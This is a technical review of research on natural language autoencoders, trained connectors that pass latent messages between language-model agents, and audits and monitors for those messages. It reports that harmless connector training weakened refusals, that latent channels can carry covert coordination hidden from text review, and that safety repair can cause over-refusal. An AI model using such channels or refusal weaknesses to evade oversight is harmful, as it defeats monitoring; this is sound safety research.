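Zhang and Turner, whose work Denamganaï summarises, came close to testing the extreme case. They trained one NLA that started from plausible descriptions and another that started from implausible ones. Their final FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. Another language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had reduced the first NLA's share from 21%.

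Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor can distinguish a true description from a false one, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 40 real conversations, he ran the NLA's description and eight alternatives through the reconstructor and measured how close each result came to the original activation.

When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the right description won all 320 comparisons, which is roughly what the training optimises for. Denamganaï then had another language model rewrite the right description to make one, two or four of its claims false, leaving 96% to 98% of the text unchanged. In one example, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against these altered versions, where chance is 50%. With one false claim, it won 60.2%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73% that includes chance.

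The angles between the activations show why the false claims are so hard to catch:

| Description given to the reconstructor | Increase in its error |
|---|---|
| Same text with one false claim | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

The reconstruction is about 22° off even with the original description, so an extra 0.06° is negligible. An accurate paraphrase adds about 30 times as much error as a false claim in the original wording.

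The experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true. If the altered claim was already false, both versions are wrong and neither should produce a better reconstruction. This would pull the results towards 50%, but a perfect reconstructor would score as low as 60% only if about 80% of the altered claims were already false. That share seems high, but Zhang and Turner's figures suggest it is possible for an NLA of this size.

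The reconstructor's output may also contain more information than this test measures. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on that output to distinguish original descriptions from superficially altered ones, and it reached 0.903 accuracy, compared with 0.533 for the angle alone. He has not yet tried the classifier on the false claims. All of the claims were about the conversation, so a person could have checked them by reading it. Nobody has run the same test on claims about what the model plans or intends, which an auditor can't check that way.

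### When the decoder's training departs from its purpose

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check directly whether a description of an activation is accurate, because they don't know what the activation encodes. Instead, they count a description as good if another network can accurately reconstruct the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is therefore itself trained on a proxy for its specified objective. Its designers want true and useful descriptions, but the loss measures how accurate the reconstruction is. The connector's loss has the same weakness because it scores only the receiver's answer, so both are cases of misspecification rather than misgeneralization.

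Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, observed the two coming apart. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly during training on tasks that resemble auditing:

- **Hidden knowledge.** They checked whether descriptions of the model's activations revealed an author's age, an author's native language or the period when a book was written. Qwen was usually better at naming these when it read the descriptions than when it read the text itself.
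- **Silent calculation.** The model had to answer a maths problem immediately, and the description had to mention a plausible method.
- **Secret words.** Other researchers had trained versions of the model to keep a word secret, and the description had to give it away.
- **Misleading hints.** The model had answered a question wrongly, and the description had to show whether a hint had caused the mistake.

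Every score improved over the first 100 rounds of training. The secret-word score then kept rising for most of the remaining 400 rounds, but the scores for maths and for the period of a book fell while reconstruction kept improving. These two tasks are disagreement cases for the NLA, and an auditor who judged it by its FVE would have picked the later version, which was worse at both. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction.

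The scores for misleading hints and for an author's age stayed flat after the first 100 rounds. For hints, the activations may not contain the answer, which is what the model would have done without the hint. Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs and several other activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If that holds generally, it seriously limits the use of these tools for detecting proxy objectives, which requires the same kind of prediction.

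### Proposed improvements

Bazzani and Mossing let the verbalizer read 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of activations at earlier positions. In the last 50 rounds of training, they also had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. This NLA did better than the standard version on most of their tests, but not on those involving hints or an author's age.

They had first tried rewarding true claims throughout training. This reduced the number of false claims, but mostly because the NLA became vague. The standard version had invented "UC Berkeley" and "Loyola Chicago" as the setting of a Korean-language event, while the new one described an "academic event or presentation announcement". The added reward had become another proxy, which the NLA could satisfy with vague claims because they are rarely false. Applying the reward only briefly at the end of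 training mostly avoided this.

The judge can also check only claims about the text and how it might continue. Its instructions neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones auditors care about most. Because descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, this could lead the verbalizer to omit them.

Reading every position in a long transcript takes a lot of compute, so Bazzani and Mossing also trained a version that reads the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Averaging helped reveal that a model had made up a fact, because the signal was present throughout the made-up passage, but it hid the secret words, which showed up mainly at a single position. How many activations to average depends on what the auditor is looking for.

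Another way to reduce false claims is to train on comparisons between descriptions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this by applying preference optimisation to the decoder. Denamganaï proposes, but has not tested, adding a term to the NLA's loss that rewards separating true descriptions from closely matched false ones.

Checking a decoder's claims about a model's inner state still requires knowing which description is true. Denamganaï suggests creating the state on purpose, for example by steering a model towards a particular personality while leaving the conversation unchanged. Two models steered differently would have identical transcripts but different activations, so a decoder could tell them apart only by reading the activations. Researchers would also need to confirm by another method that the steering had produced the intended state.

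## Connector experiments: what ordinary training changes

A connector outputs a list of vectors that goes straight into another model, so people can't check its effect by reading the output, as they can with the text that an adapter changes. The best evidence of what connectors learn comes from training them on harmless data and measuring how the systems that contain them change.

### Why agents exchange latent messages

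Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, surveys eighteen methods that let agents exchange internal states instead of text. These latent messages are attractive partly because they are faster and keep information that is lost when the sender picks a word, such as the alternatives it was considering. One token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal state can hold more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of latent messages, because a text message has many tokens and much of an internal state may be useless to the receiver.

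Latent messages take three main forms. Embeddings are the vectors that enter a model's first layer. Hidden states are the outputs of a layer and reflect more of the sender's computation. A key-value (KV) cache holds what attention has stored about every earlier token in every layer. It preserves the most information, but it is also the largest form and the most closely tied to one model's design.

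Most of the methods in Liu's survey assume that both agents run the same model, so the vectors need no translation. If the models differ, a connector has to map one model's states to the other's. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) describes connectors from NVIDIA that are linear maps researchers can calculate directly, along with a design that trains several translator modules. Liu recommends keeping natural language wherever people need to review what the agents tell each other.

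### Training a connector on answers

The connectors in the main safety experiment follow a design by Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*. Their link between two different models turns a hidden state h into

R(h) = W₃h + W₂σ(W₁h)

The first term is a linear translation. The second is a correction, where σ is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. Training adjusts only the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃.

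Each agent also has an inner link, which feeds its hidden states back into its own input so it can continue "thinking" without writing words. Zou and colleagues first train the inner links to produce vectors that resemble the embeddings of the reference text, then train the links between agents on the last agent's answers alone. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same two kinds of link and trains them the same way.

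In one configuration, Zou and colleagues trained about 13 million parameters, or 0.31% of the total. Across all their tests, the system's accuracy was on average 8.3% higher than the best alternative's, and it ran 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast as a version that communicated in text. Their nine benchmarks cover maths, science, medicine, search and programming, but none measures whether the system still refuses harmful requests.

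### Harmless training, more harmful answers

Huzaifa and colleagues measured this in September 2026. They built three systems from small safety-trained models and compared a text version of each with a version that used trained connectors:

- In the two-agent system, Llama-3.2-3B writes a plan and Qwen2.5-3B solves the problem.
- In the sequential system, Gemma-3-1B plans, Llama-3.2-1B refines the plan and Qwen3-1.7B solves the problem.
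- In the mixture system, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B act as experts, and Qwen3-8B combines their contributions.

The training data was 1,904 mathematics examples, with some additional supervision for the agents in the middle. The agents stayed frozen. Each connector passed on at most 80 hidden states per message, and the three systems had between 27 million and 111 million trainable parameters.

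The researchers then sent the systems harmful requests from four benchmarks. Harmful compliance is the average of the four scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three of the scores are the percentage of responses that a classifier judged compliant, and the fourth, StrongREJECT, measures how much help each response gave. MATH500 is a set of 500 maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions.

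| System | Messages | Harmful compliance | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent | Text | 4.4 | 51.5% | 33.7% |
| Two-agent | Latent | 31.1 | 65.3% | 35.7% |
| Sequential | Text | 3.2 | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| Sequential | Latent | 31.7 | 59.5% | 30.2% |
| Mixture | Text | 12.5 | 80.6% | 34.7% |
| Mixture | Latent | 20.8 | 76.8% | 43.2% |

Latent messages also cut the number of tokens in every system, by 30% to 53%. An engineer who looked only at accuracy and token use would have approved all three sets of connectors, perhaps with some hesitation about the mixture system's maths results.

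Harmful compliance was higher in a system's latent version than in its text version in 11 of 12 comparisons, each on a single benchmark. The exception was the mixture system on StrongREJECT, where it fell from 18.8 to 11.8. The largest increases are far too big to be sampling noise. On HarmBench, the two-agent system complied with about 8 of 200 requests in its text version and about 79 in its latent version. But the published results don't show how much the scores would vary if the same connectors were retrained from a different random seed.

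The prompt may also have made the last agent easier to push towards answering than it would be under ordinary instructions. For harmful requests, the agent's instructions included "Respond directly and completely to the request below." That wording can't account for the effect of training, because it was the same before and after.

### Finding where the refusals went

Huzaifa and colleagues measured the probability that the receiver's first token in the two-agent system would begin a refusal. They also tried writing the start of a refusal for the receiver.

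| What the receiver got | Probability of opening with a refusal | Harmful compliance | Harmful compliance after a forced refusal opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 0.82 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| A text message | 0.84 | 4.4 | not given |
| A message from an untrained connector | 0.94 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| A message from a trained connector | 0.29 | 31.1 | 0.0 |

The untrained connector is the most useful control. It has the same shape as the trained one and puts vectors in the same place in the receiver's input, but it keeps its random starting weights. With it, the receiver refused about as often as it did with no message. Training therefore explains the loss of refusals, since inserting strange vectors alone didn't cause it.

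This control also gives a better estimate of how much training changed. Text and latent messages differ by 26.7 points in this system, and training accounts for 22.6 of those points. The other 4.1 are the difference between the text version and the untrained connector. Perhaps a planner's refusal in text makes the solver more likely to refuse, and this effect is lost with latent messages.

Forcing the first few tokens of the receiver's output was enough to undo the change. Harmful compliance fell from 31.1 to 9.6 when the researchers forced the first token to be "I", to 3.7 with "No", and to 1.6 with "Sorry". A five-token refusal opening reduced it to zero. Huzaifa and colleagues report that "I" recovers 69% of the effect, but that percentage treats zero as the normal level. The untrained connector's level was 8.5, so forcing "I" removes about 95% of what training added.

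The receiver therefore kept its ability to refuse. This is partly true by construction, because its weights never changed and removing the connector would restore its old behaviour. The forced openings also show that the receiver continues to refuse with the trained message in its input, as long as something starts the refusal.

The first token is an imperfect measure of refusal, however. The researchers counted one of the sequential system's responses as a refusal although it began "The act of robbing a bank at gunpoint is a serious crime". A measure based on openings such as "I" or "Sorry" would miss it. Forced openings also lower compliance when the connector is absent or untrained, so the result doesn't prove that a missing opening was the only problem.

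Huzaifa and colleagues relate their diagnosis to earlier work on "shallow" safety alignment, which found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests a possible reason for this fragility, based on a comparison of the changes that different safe answers call for during training. A stock refusal called for about as large a change as an arbitrary fixed string, and in a partly similar direction. A natural response written for the specific request called for a much smaller change in a nearly unrelated direction. If a model learns its stock refusals much as it would learn an arbitrary string, they may be easy to dislodge.

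### Why the missing signal is only part of the explanation

The researchers' explanation is that training on answers rewards completing the task and never rewards refusing. Every maths problem in the training set has an answer, so training doesn't penalise a connector for making the receiver less likely to refuse.

Their second training method shows that this can't be the full explanation. They started with the same untrained connectors and maths data but used reinforcement learning. The system writes several answers to each problem, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

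| System | Harmful compliance, supervised | Harmful compliance, reinforcement learning | MATH500, supervised | MATH500, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent | 31.1 | 7.9 | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| Sequential | 31.7 | 19.6 | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Mixture | 20.8 | 5.7 | 76.8% | 79.0% |

Reinforcement learning on maths doesn't reward refusals either. Yet the two-agent system scored slightly below the untrained connector's 8.5, and the mixture system was safer than its text version. Only the sequential system was still much less safe than with text. The systems also became better at maths, so the loss of refusals wasn't necessary for improving accuracy.

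A likely reason for the difference is that the two methods score different text. The supervised loss counts every token of the reference answer, including the first, so a connector can reduce it by getting the receiver to begin like a worked solution. Reinforcement learning scores the receiver's own answers, and the receiver already had a suitable way to begin a maths answer, so there was less to gain from changing how it starts. If this is right, leaving the first few tokens out of the supervised loss should preserve most of the refusals, but Huzaifa and colleagues didn't try that. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may just have moved the connectors less far from where they started.

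### A learned objective or a side effect?

The connector may have learned a proxy objective, "get the receiver to answer", which fits the maths problems as well as "pass on a useful plan" does. The two objectives would then disagree on harmful requests, because a good system should decline them.

The rival explanation is that refusals are delicate and almost any change to a model can disturb them. A good deal of evidence from work without such connectors supports this. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes how models often refuse far fewer harmful requests after ordinary training on a specialist subject. Rounding numbers, which involves no training and has no objective, can also disrupt safety behaviour. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) stored the KV caches of eleven models, with 3.8 billion to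 72 billion parameters, at lower numerical precision. Safety behaviour broke down suddenly, at a precision that ranged from 6 bits per number to 2 depending on the model, and the usual measure of how well a model predicts text didn't reveal the breakdown.

The closest study to a replication also supports the rival reading. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied connectors that translate one model's KV cache into another's. They fitted the connectors to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed itself, so the loss included no task answers. Their receivers were also larger, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters in the main tests. With nothing tampered with, compliance with ordinary harmful requests on HarmBench rose significantly in 13 of 24 settings, by up to 24.6 percentage points. In seven of those 13, it was also significantly higher than the sender's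 own rate, so the sender's weaker refusals don't fully explain the increase.

In four of the eight settings with Llama models, compliance fell instead, although only two of those drops remained when the researchers sampled the model's words with some randomness. A general push towards answering should not lower compliance in any setting. Imprecise translation fits these results better because it could make refusals either more or less common.

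But the fragility of refusals doesn't explain all the results. The untrained connector fed the receiver meaningless vectors, and the receiver became more likely to open with a refusal. Baser and colleagues also found that connectors with cruder translations, which lowered the receiver's maths accuracy more, tended, if anything, to raise compliance less (a rank correlation of −0.40).

The training text also mattered. On average across the published results, connectors fitted on web pages raised compliance by about 1 point, and those fitted on chat conversations raised it by about 8. Chat data presumably consists mostly of an assistant doing what it was asked, so we would expect this difference if connectors pick up a tendency to answer from their data, even when the loss doesn't score answers. The pattern held in 8 of 12 pairs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

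It is too early to call this a learned objective, even in the looser sense. The proposed objective, "get the receiver to answer", has been tested on only one kind of new case, and its prediction was wrong for the mixture system on StrongREJECT. The evidence shows only that supervised training on maths made one receiver much less likely to begin a refusal, and that the same training raised harmful compliance in two other systems.

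Harmless disagreement cases would be a better test. An evaluator could give the two-agent system maths problems with a necessary fact missing, where the right response is to say so. If the trained connector pushes the receiver towards answering, the receiver should make up answers to more of these problems than it does with an untrained connector. If training only disturbed the receiver's handling of harmful requests, the receiver should do about equally well with either connector. Researchers could also check whether the message depends on the question at all by replacing it with the message from another question.

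### Retraining with a safety reward

Deliberately tampering with connectors can raise harmful compliance much further than ordinary training does. Huzaifa and colleagues tested their repair only on tampered connectors, in three versions of each system, so its effect on ordinary connectors is unknown.

The repair uses reinforcement learning and again leaves the agents frozen. Training alternates between harmful requests and maths problems. A response to a harmful request scores higher if it opens with a recognisable refusal and if a judging model rates it as giving little help. Using both signals prevents a system from scoring well by apologising and then complying. For a maths problem, the score depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct.

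After 300 steps, average harmful compliance across the nine tampered systems fell from 70.3 to 4.8. All nine ended up safer than the same system with ordinary connectors. Some of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the harmful requests used for the repair came from AdvBench and the judging model came from StrongREJECT, two of the four tests. But the repaired systems also averaged 6.5 on HarmBench, which has its own requests and classifier.

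The average cost seems small. Accuracy on MATH500 was 67.4%, compared with 67.2% for ordinary connectors, and on GPQA-Diamond 33.6% compared with 36.4%. These averages conceal a large difference between the systems:

| System | MATH500, ordinary connectors | MATH500, repaired | GPQA-Diamond, ordinary connectors | GPQA-Diamond, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent | 65.3% | 60.0% | 35.7% | 27.9% |
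| Sequential | 59.5% | 63.7% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Mixture | 76.8% | 78.5% | 43.2% | 43.0% |

Each figure for the repaired connectors is the mean of three repairs. Nearly all of the loss is in the two-agent system, which got worse at both tests. The ordinary connectors are also an easy baseline for maths, since they had only supervised training. Connectors trained with reinforcement learning on maths alone averaged 71.5% on MATH500, about four points more than the repaired ones, although the repaired ones had a worse starting point.

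Maths and science questions also can't show whether a repaired system refuses too much. The safety reward rises when the receiver refuses, so a connector could increase it by making the receiver refuse anything that looks dangerous. Safety training has had this effect on models that read images. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that, after one round of such training, a model refused nearly half of a set of safe instructions when they came with a blank white image. The training in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did better, but it still raised refusals of harmless requests from 15.3% to 24.7%. Anyone who repairs a connector should also test how often the system refuses harmless requests.

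### Connectors between vision and language

Models that take images as input also contain a connector, a projection layer that turns the output of an image-processing network into vectors a language model can process alongside text. Engineers have trained these layers for years, so they are an obvious place to look for the same effect.

*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) found that teaching a language model to handle images weakened its safety even when the training data was safe. But the training changed both the language model and the connector, so either could be responsible. Freezing the layers most involved in refusing reduced the damage, mainly on text benchmarks and only modestly on image benchmarks.

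*SPA-VL* (2024) comes closer to isolating the connector, but it studied safety training rather than ordinary training. It compared training the language model alone with training the language model and the projection layer together. The two did about equally well on harmful text, but including the projection layer gave consistently better results on tests with images. The paper suggests this is probably because the projection layer helps the model notice harmful content in a picture. A direct replication of the maths experiment would freeze the image network and the language model, train only the projection layer on harmless pictures, and compare refusals before and after.

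## Testing and monitoring the messages connectors carry

People can't read a latent message, but they can test it by replacing it with another and comparing what the receiver does with each. This can show whether a connector passes on anything the receiver uses. A monitor can make the same kind of comparison to look for messages that push the receiver towards harmful actions.

### Signalling and listening

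*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where the message is statistically related to what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that signalling alone doesn't guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore even a very informative message.

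Lowe and colleagues trained agents that behaved in exactly this way. Two agents exchanged messages and then each chose one of two moves, with payoffs that changed at random every round. The researchers measured signalling by speaker consistency,

SC = Σ p(a, m) log( p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) )

where m is an agent's message, a is its own next move, and the sum runs over all combinations. The result is zero when message and move are unrelated. The trained agents reached 0.202, and one of them visibly signalled its next move. But when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery, throughout training, the agents' original messages still reached 0.198. Those messages couldn't have helped anyone. With normal delivery, changing the message made almost no difference to the other agent's move in 89% of test games.

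The correlation between messages and moves came from the design of the network. Each agent computed both from the same internal layer, which training had organised around the choice of move. Speaker consistency, which measures this correlation, was 0.171 even when training never adjusted the message output, and it fell to 0.028 when moves and messages had separate networks.

Signalling is even less surprising in a connector, which computes its message directly from the sender's internal states. If a probe can decode the sender's answer from the message, then the message contains the answer, but the receiver may not use it.

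To measure listening, the tester has to change the message. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the influence of message m on the receiver's action a in situation s as

c = D_KL( p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s) )

Here p(a | s) is the receiver's average behaviour over the messages the sender could have sent instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. If the receiver chooses one of two options 90% of the time after this message but 50% of the time on average, the influence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

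The measure has to take the situation into account. Lowe and colleagues describe a receiver that always makes the best reply to a truthful announcement. The best reply depends on the payoffs in that round, so over many rounds each announcement precedes each reply equally often. A measure that ignores the payoffs would score this receiver at zero, although the receiver relies on every message. Averaging over time can also hide listening. In Jaques and colleagues' games, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in less than 10% of time steps.

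Removing a message to test whether it matters can give a misleading result. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, such as a message of all zeros, even if the original message contained nothing useful. A better control is to replace the message with a normal one that has the wrong content.

### The causal audit

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, built an audit of latent messages around that control. They intercept the message just before it enters the receiver and then give the receiver one of four things:

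- **Current-example message.** This is the sender's real message about the problem at hand.
- **Other-example message.** The sender produced this one for a different problem from the same test, and it has about the same length.
- **Self-generated message.** The receiver produces this message for itself, with the same amount of computation.
- **No message.**

The receiver's prompt, weights and way of choosing words stay the same. Let P be the receiver's probabilities for what it writes next and U its average accuracy. The subscripts cur, oth, self and 0 mark the four settings. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ.

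| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling (PS) | I(M; X) | How much the message M reveals about a fact X, here whether the sender's own answer is correct |
| Positive listening (PL) | average of D(P_cur, P_0) | How much the presence of a message changes the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence of communication (CIC) | average of D(P_cur, P_oth) | How much the predictions depend on which problem the message is about |
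| Content-attributable gain (CAG) | U_cur − U_oth | The difference in accuracy between the right message and one about another problem |
| Self-substitution gap (SSG) | U_cur − U_self | The difference in accuracy between the sender's message and the receiver's own |

The overall effect of the channel on accuracy then splits into two parts:

U_cur − U_0 = (U_oth − U_0) + (U_cur − U_oth)

The first bracket is the effect of receiving a message about the wrong problem, and the second is the CAG. The equation holds without any assumption about how the models work, because U_oth cancels.

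Zhang and Emu applied the audit to LatentMAS, a system in which the sender passes its KV cache to the receiver. With Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, they ran 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, three times each. In percentage points, the result was

−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

The content of the messages affects the receiver's accuracy. A message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right message recovered 5.17 of them. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. An engineer who only compared accuracy with and without messages would see three fewer correct answers out of 300 with messages, and might wrongly conclude that the receiver ignores them.

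The gain of 5.17 points could arise because the right content helps or because the wrong content misleads, so it doesn't show that the sender taught the receiver anything. The receiver did about as well with no message as with the sender's, and its accuracy was 2 points higher with a message it generated itself, although the interval for that difference includes zero.

| Test and model | Problems and runs | Overall effect | Effect of another problem's message | CAG |
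|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100, three runs | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 (interval excludes zero) |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60, two runs | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH500, 4B | 60, one run | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 (0.42 to 12.50) |
| MATH500, 8B | 40, one run | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 (interval includes zero) |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80, two runs | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 (interval includes zero) |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40, two runs | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 (interval includes zero) |

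On MATH500, which has harder maths problems, the messages improved accuracy considerably. But more than half of the gain for the 4B model, and most of it for the 8B model, also appeared when the message was about another problem. On GSM8K, the effect of receiving a message about another problem and the added effect of receiving one about the right problem both had opposite signs in the two models. Zhang and Emu take this as evidence that the same accuracy can result from different effects, but the samples are small, and the 8B model's overall gain on GSM8K is two answers out of 120.

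Some of these results are fragile, including the largest SSG, which was on MATH500. There, the 8B model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, with an interval of 2.50 to 20.00. The difference is four problems out of 40, and resampling would produce this interval if the model solved four problems only with the sender's message and none only with its own. An exact sign test on that split gives p = 0.125, which is weaker evidence than the interval suggests.

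The size of the change in the receiver's predictions did not reliably indicate whether accuracy improved. In some MATH500 runs, accuracy improved even though the message barely changed the probabilities for the first word. In some GSM8K and ARC-Challenge runs, those probabilities changed a great deal but accuracy did not improve. A tester therefore can't rely on these changes instead of measuring how the message affects the answers.

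### A larger audit of the same relay

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested LatentMAS with 500 problems and five runs for each setting. On GSM8K, they found a CAG of 1.52 points for the 4B model (90% interval 1.08 to 1.96) and 0.00 for the 8B model (−0.98 to 0.98). Zhang and Emu's estimates of 5.17 and −2.29 were probably both too far from zero, though differences in the problems and settings may explain part of the gap.

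The larger audit nevertheless reproduces the pattern for the 4B model. Cheng and colleagues used a cache filled with zeros in place of no message, and the receiver scored 92.00% with it. It scored 89.24% with another problem's cache and 90.76% with the right one, so the same equation gives

−1.24 = −2.76 + 1.52

On MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, their results support Lowe and colleagues' warning about removing messages. Zeroing the cache lowered the 8B model's score by 14.7 points, while using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. A tester who had only zeroed the cache would have attributed the gain to the cache's content, when almost any well-formed cache could provide it.

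The receiver could solve all these problems without help, so a CAG near zero might mean either that the channel carries nothing or that the receiver doesn't need what it carries. To find out which, Cheng and colleagues gave the sender a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up code word. The receiver saw only a four-option question about which name went with a given word. With the right cache, the 8B model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer, it scored 23% to 25%, about chance.

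When the receiver was given a cache from another question's list, it scored only about 11%, and in about 64% of cases it gave the other question's answer. This shows that the channel carries content and that the receiver uses that content even when it is wrong.

### The relay has no trained part

LatentMAS contains no learned connector. In the design by Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent feeds its last-layer states back into its own input. These states don't look like ordinary input, so the system first multiplies them by a matrix

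W_a ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

where W_in and W_out are the model's existing input and output embeddings and the plus sign stands for a pseudo-inverse, a kind of approximate inverse. A computer calculates W_a once, without any training. The sender's KV cache then goes in front of the receiver's own, layer by layer. Both agents are copies of the same model, so the cache needs no translation.

The audits of LatentMAS therefore provide no evidence about what connectors learn. The relay has no training signal of its own, so it has no learned objective that could differ from the specified one. If a message from another problem lowers accuracy, the cause is how the language model handles a cache it didn't produce.

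The method still applies to learned connectors, because it only requires access to the point where the message enters the receiver. To isolate the effect of training, a tester should also include a message from an untrained connector of the same shape, as Huzaifa and colleagues did.

### Swap tests on learned connectors

Cheng and colleagues also tested C2C (Cache-to-Cache), which does have a trained part. Liu describes this part as a small learned module that blends the sender's cache into the receiver's. They used the released version, which connects Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy on the code-word task, averaged over three runs of 500 questions.

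| What the receiver got | LatentMAS, no trained part | C2C, trained connector |
|---|---|---|
| The list as ordinary text | 100% | 99.8% |
| The right message | 100% | 23.0% |
| A message about another question's list | 11.1% | 22.7% |
| A message about an irrelevant list | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Zeros | 1.8% | 6.0% |

The trained connector passed on no detectable information about the list. The receiver did much better with any real message than with zeros, so an evaluator who compared only those two settings would have thought the connector was working.

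These questions are disagreement cases for a connector. A connector that passes on what the sender knows and one that only puts the receiver in a good state for answering might score equally well on benchmarks the receiver can solve alone, but only the first can help with the code words. C2C's result is evidence against its being the first kind. But the names and code words were random seven-letter strings, which the connector probably never saw in training, so it may be unable to transmit them. Cheng and colleagues also stress that their finding doesn't make C2C's reported benchmark gains spurious. Repeating the test with ordinary facts would give better evidence of the connector's objective.

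Another learned connector did pass on specific information. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) studied models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Their connector compresses the sender's state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, and both models stay frozen. They tested it on 1,000 science questions, each with eight possible answers. Each question depends on two facts, and each agent saw only one.

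The receiver scored 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message about another question. The content effect, which is the difference between the scores with the right and wrong messages, is therefore 34.0 points (95% interval 30.7 to 37.2). This greatly overstates how much the connector helps, because the right message raised the score by only 8.2 points over no message, while the wrong message lowered it by 25.8.

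The swap also doesn't show whether the message carries the fact the sender saw or only the sender's guess at the answer, such as "option C". It may carry a guess because the researchers trained the connector's encoder partly with a classifier that had to read the correct answer's label from the message. The replacement message in the swap came from a question with a different answer label, so a bare guess would have misled the receiver just as a fact could.

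A tester could distinguish between these explanations by listing the options in a different order for each agent. If the message carries a label, the receiver should choose whichever option has that label in its own list. If the message carries the fact, the order shouldn't affect its choice.

Gazzaev and colleagues ran a more precise test on a simpler task made of lookup facts. They changed one fact in the sender's text, left the receiver's text alone, and worked out in advance which answer the new fact implied. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the implied answer in 72.9%. This is better evidence than a random swap because it tests a prediction about the message's content. A message that only pushed the receiver towards answering, or put it in a favourable state, wouldn't lead it to the new answer.

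Swap tests could also help explain why some connectors make receivers comply with harmful requests. If compliance stayed as high after the original message was swapped for one from a harmless maths problem, the cause would be something the connector adds to every message.

### A monitor for abnormal messages

Unlike an audit, which compares averages over many prepared examples, a monitor has to judge individual messages while the system runs. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) designed one in *Beyond the Transcript* to detect agents that use latent messages to coordinate harmful behaviour that their public text doesn't reveal. They fit the monitor only to normal messages, because a classifier trained on known attacks might miss new ones. Each of its three layers gives a score.

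Layer 1 measures distance from normal messages:

S₁ = (1/m) Σ ((x_j − μ_j) / σ_j)²

The list x contains m numbers describing the sender's message and the receiver's internal state. μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of the jth number among normal messages in the same context. Normal messages score about 1 on average, and a message whose numbers are all two standard deviations from their means scores 4.

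Layer 2 measures the change in the receiver's action. The tests took place in a simulated auction, where the harmful behaviour was bidding too low. Let p be the receiver's probabilities for the possible bids when it gets the message, and q the probabilities in a matched control, preferably the same decision with the message blocked. Then

S₂ = max(0, E_q[a] − E_p[a]) + 5 D_KL(p ‖ q)

where E is the average bid under each distribution. Suppose the receiver would bid 10 or 20 with equal probability in the control, but bids 10 with probability 0.8 after the message. The average bid falls from 15 to 12, and the divergence is about 0.19, so S₂ = 3 + 5 × 0.19 ≈ 4. If the message had made the high bid more likely by the same amount, only the second term would count, and the score would be about 1. The balance between the terms depends on the unit of currency, because counting the bids in cents would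 multiply the first term by 100 and leave the second unchanged.

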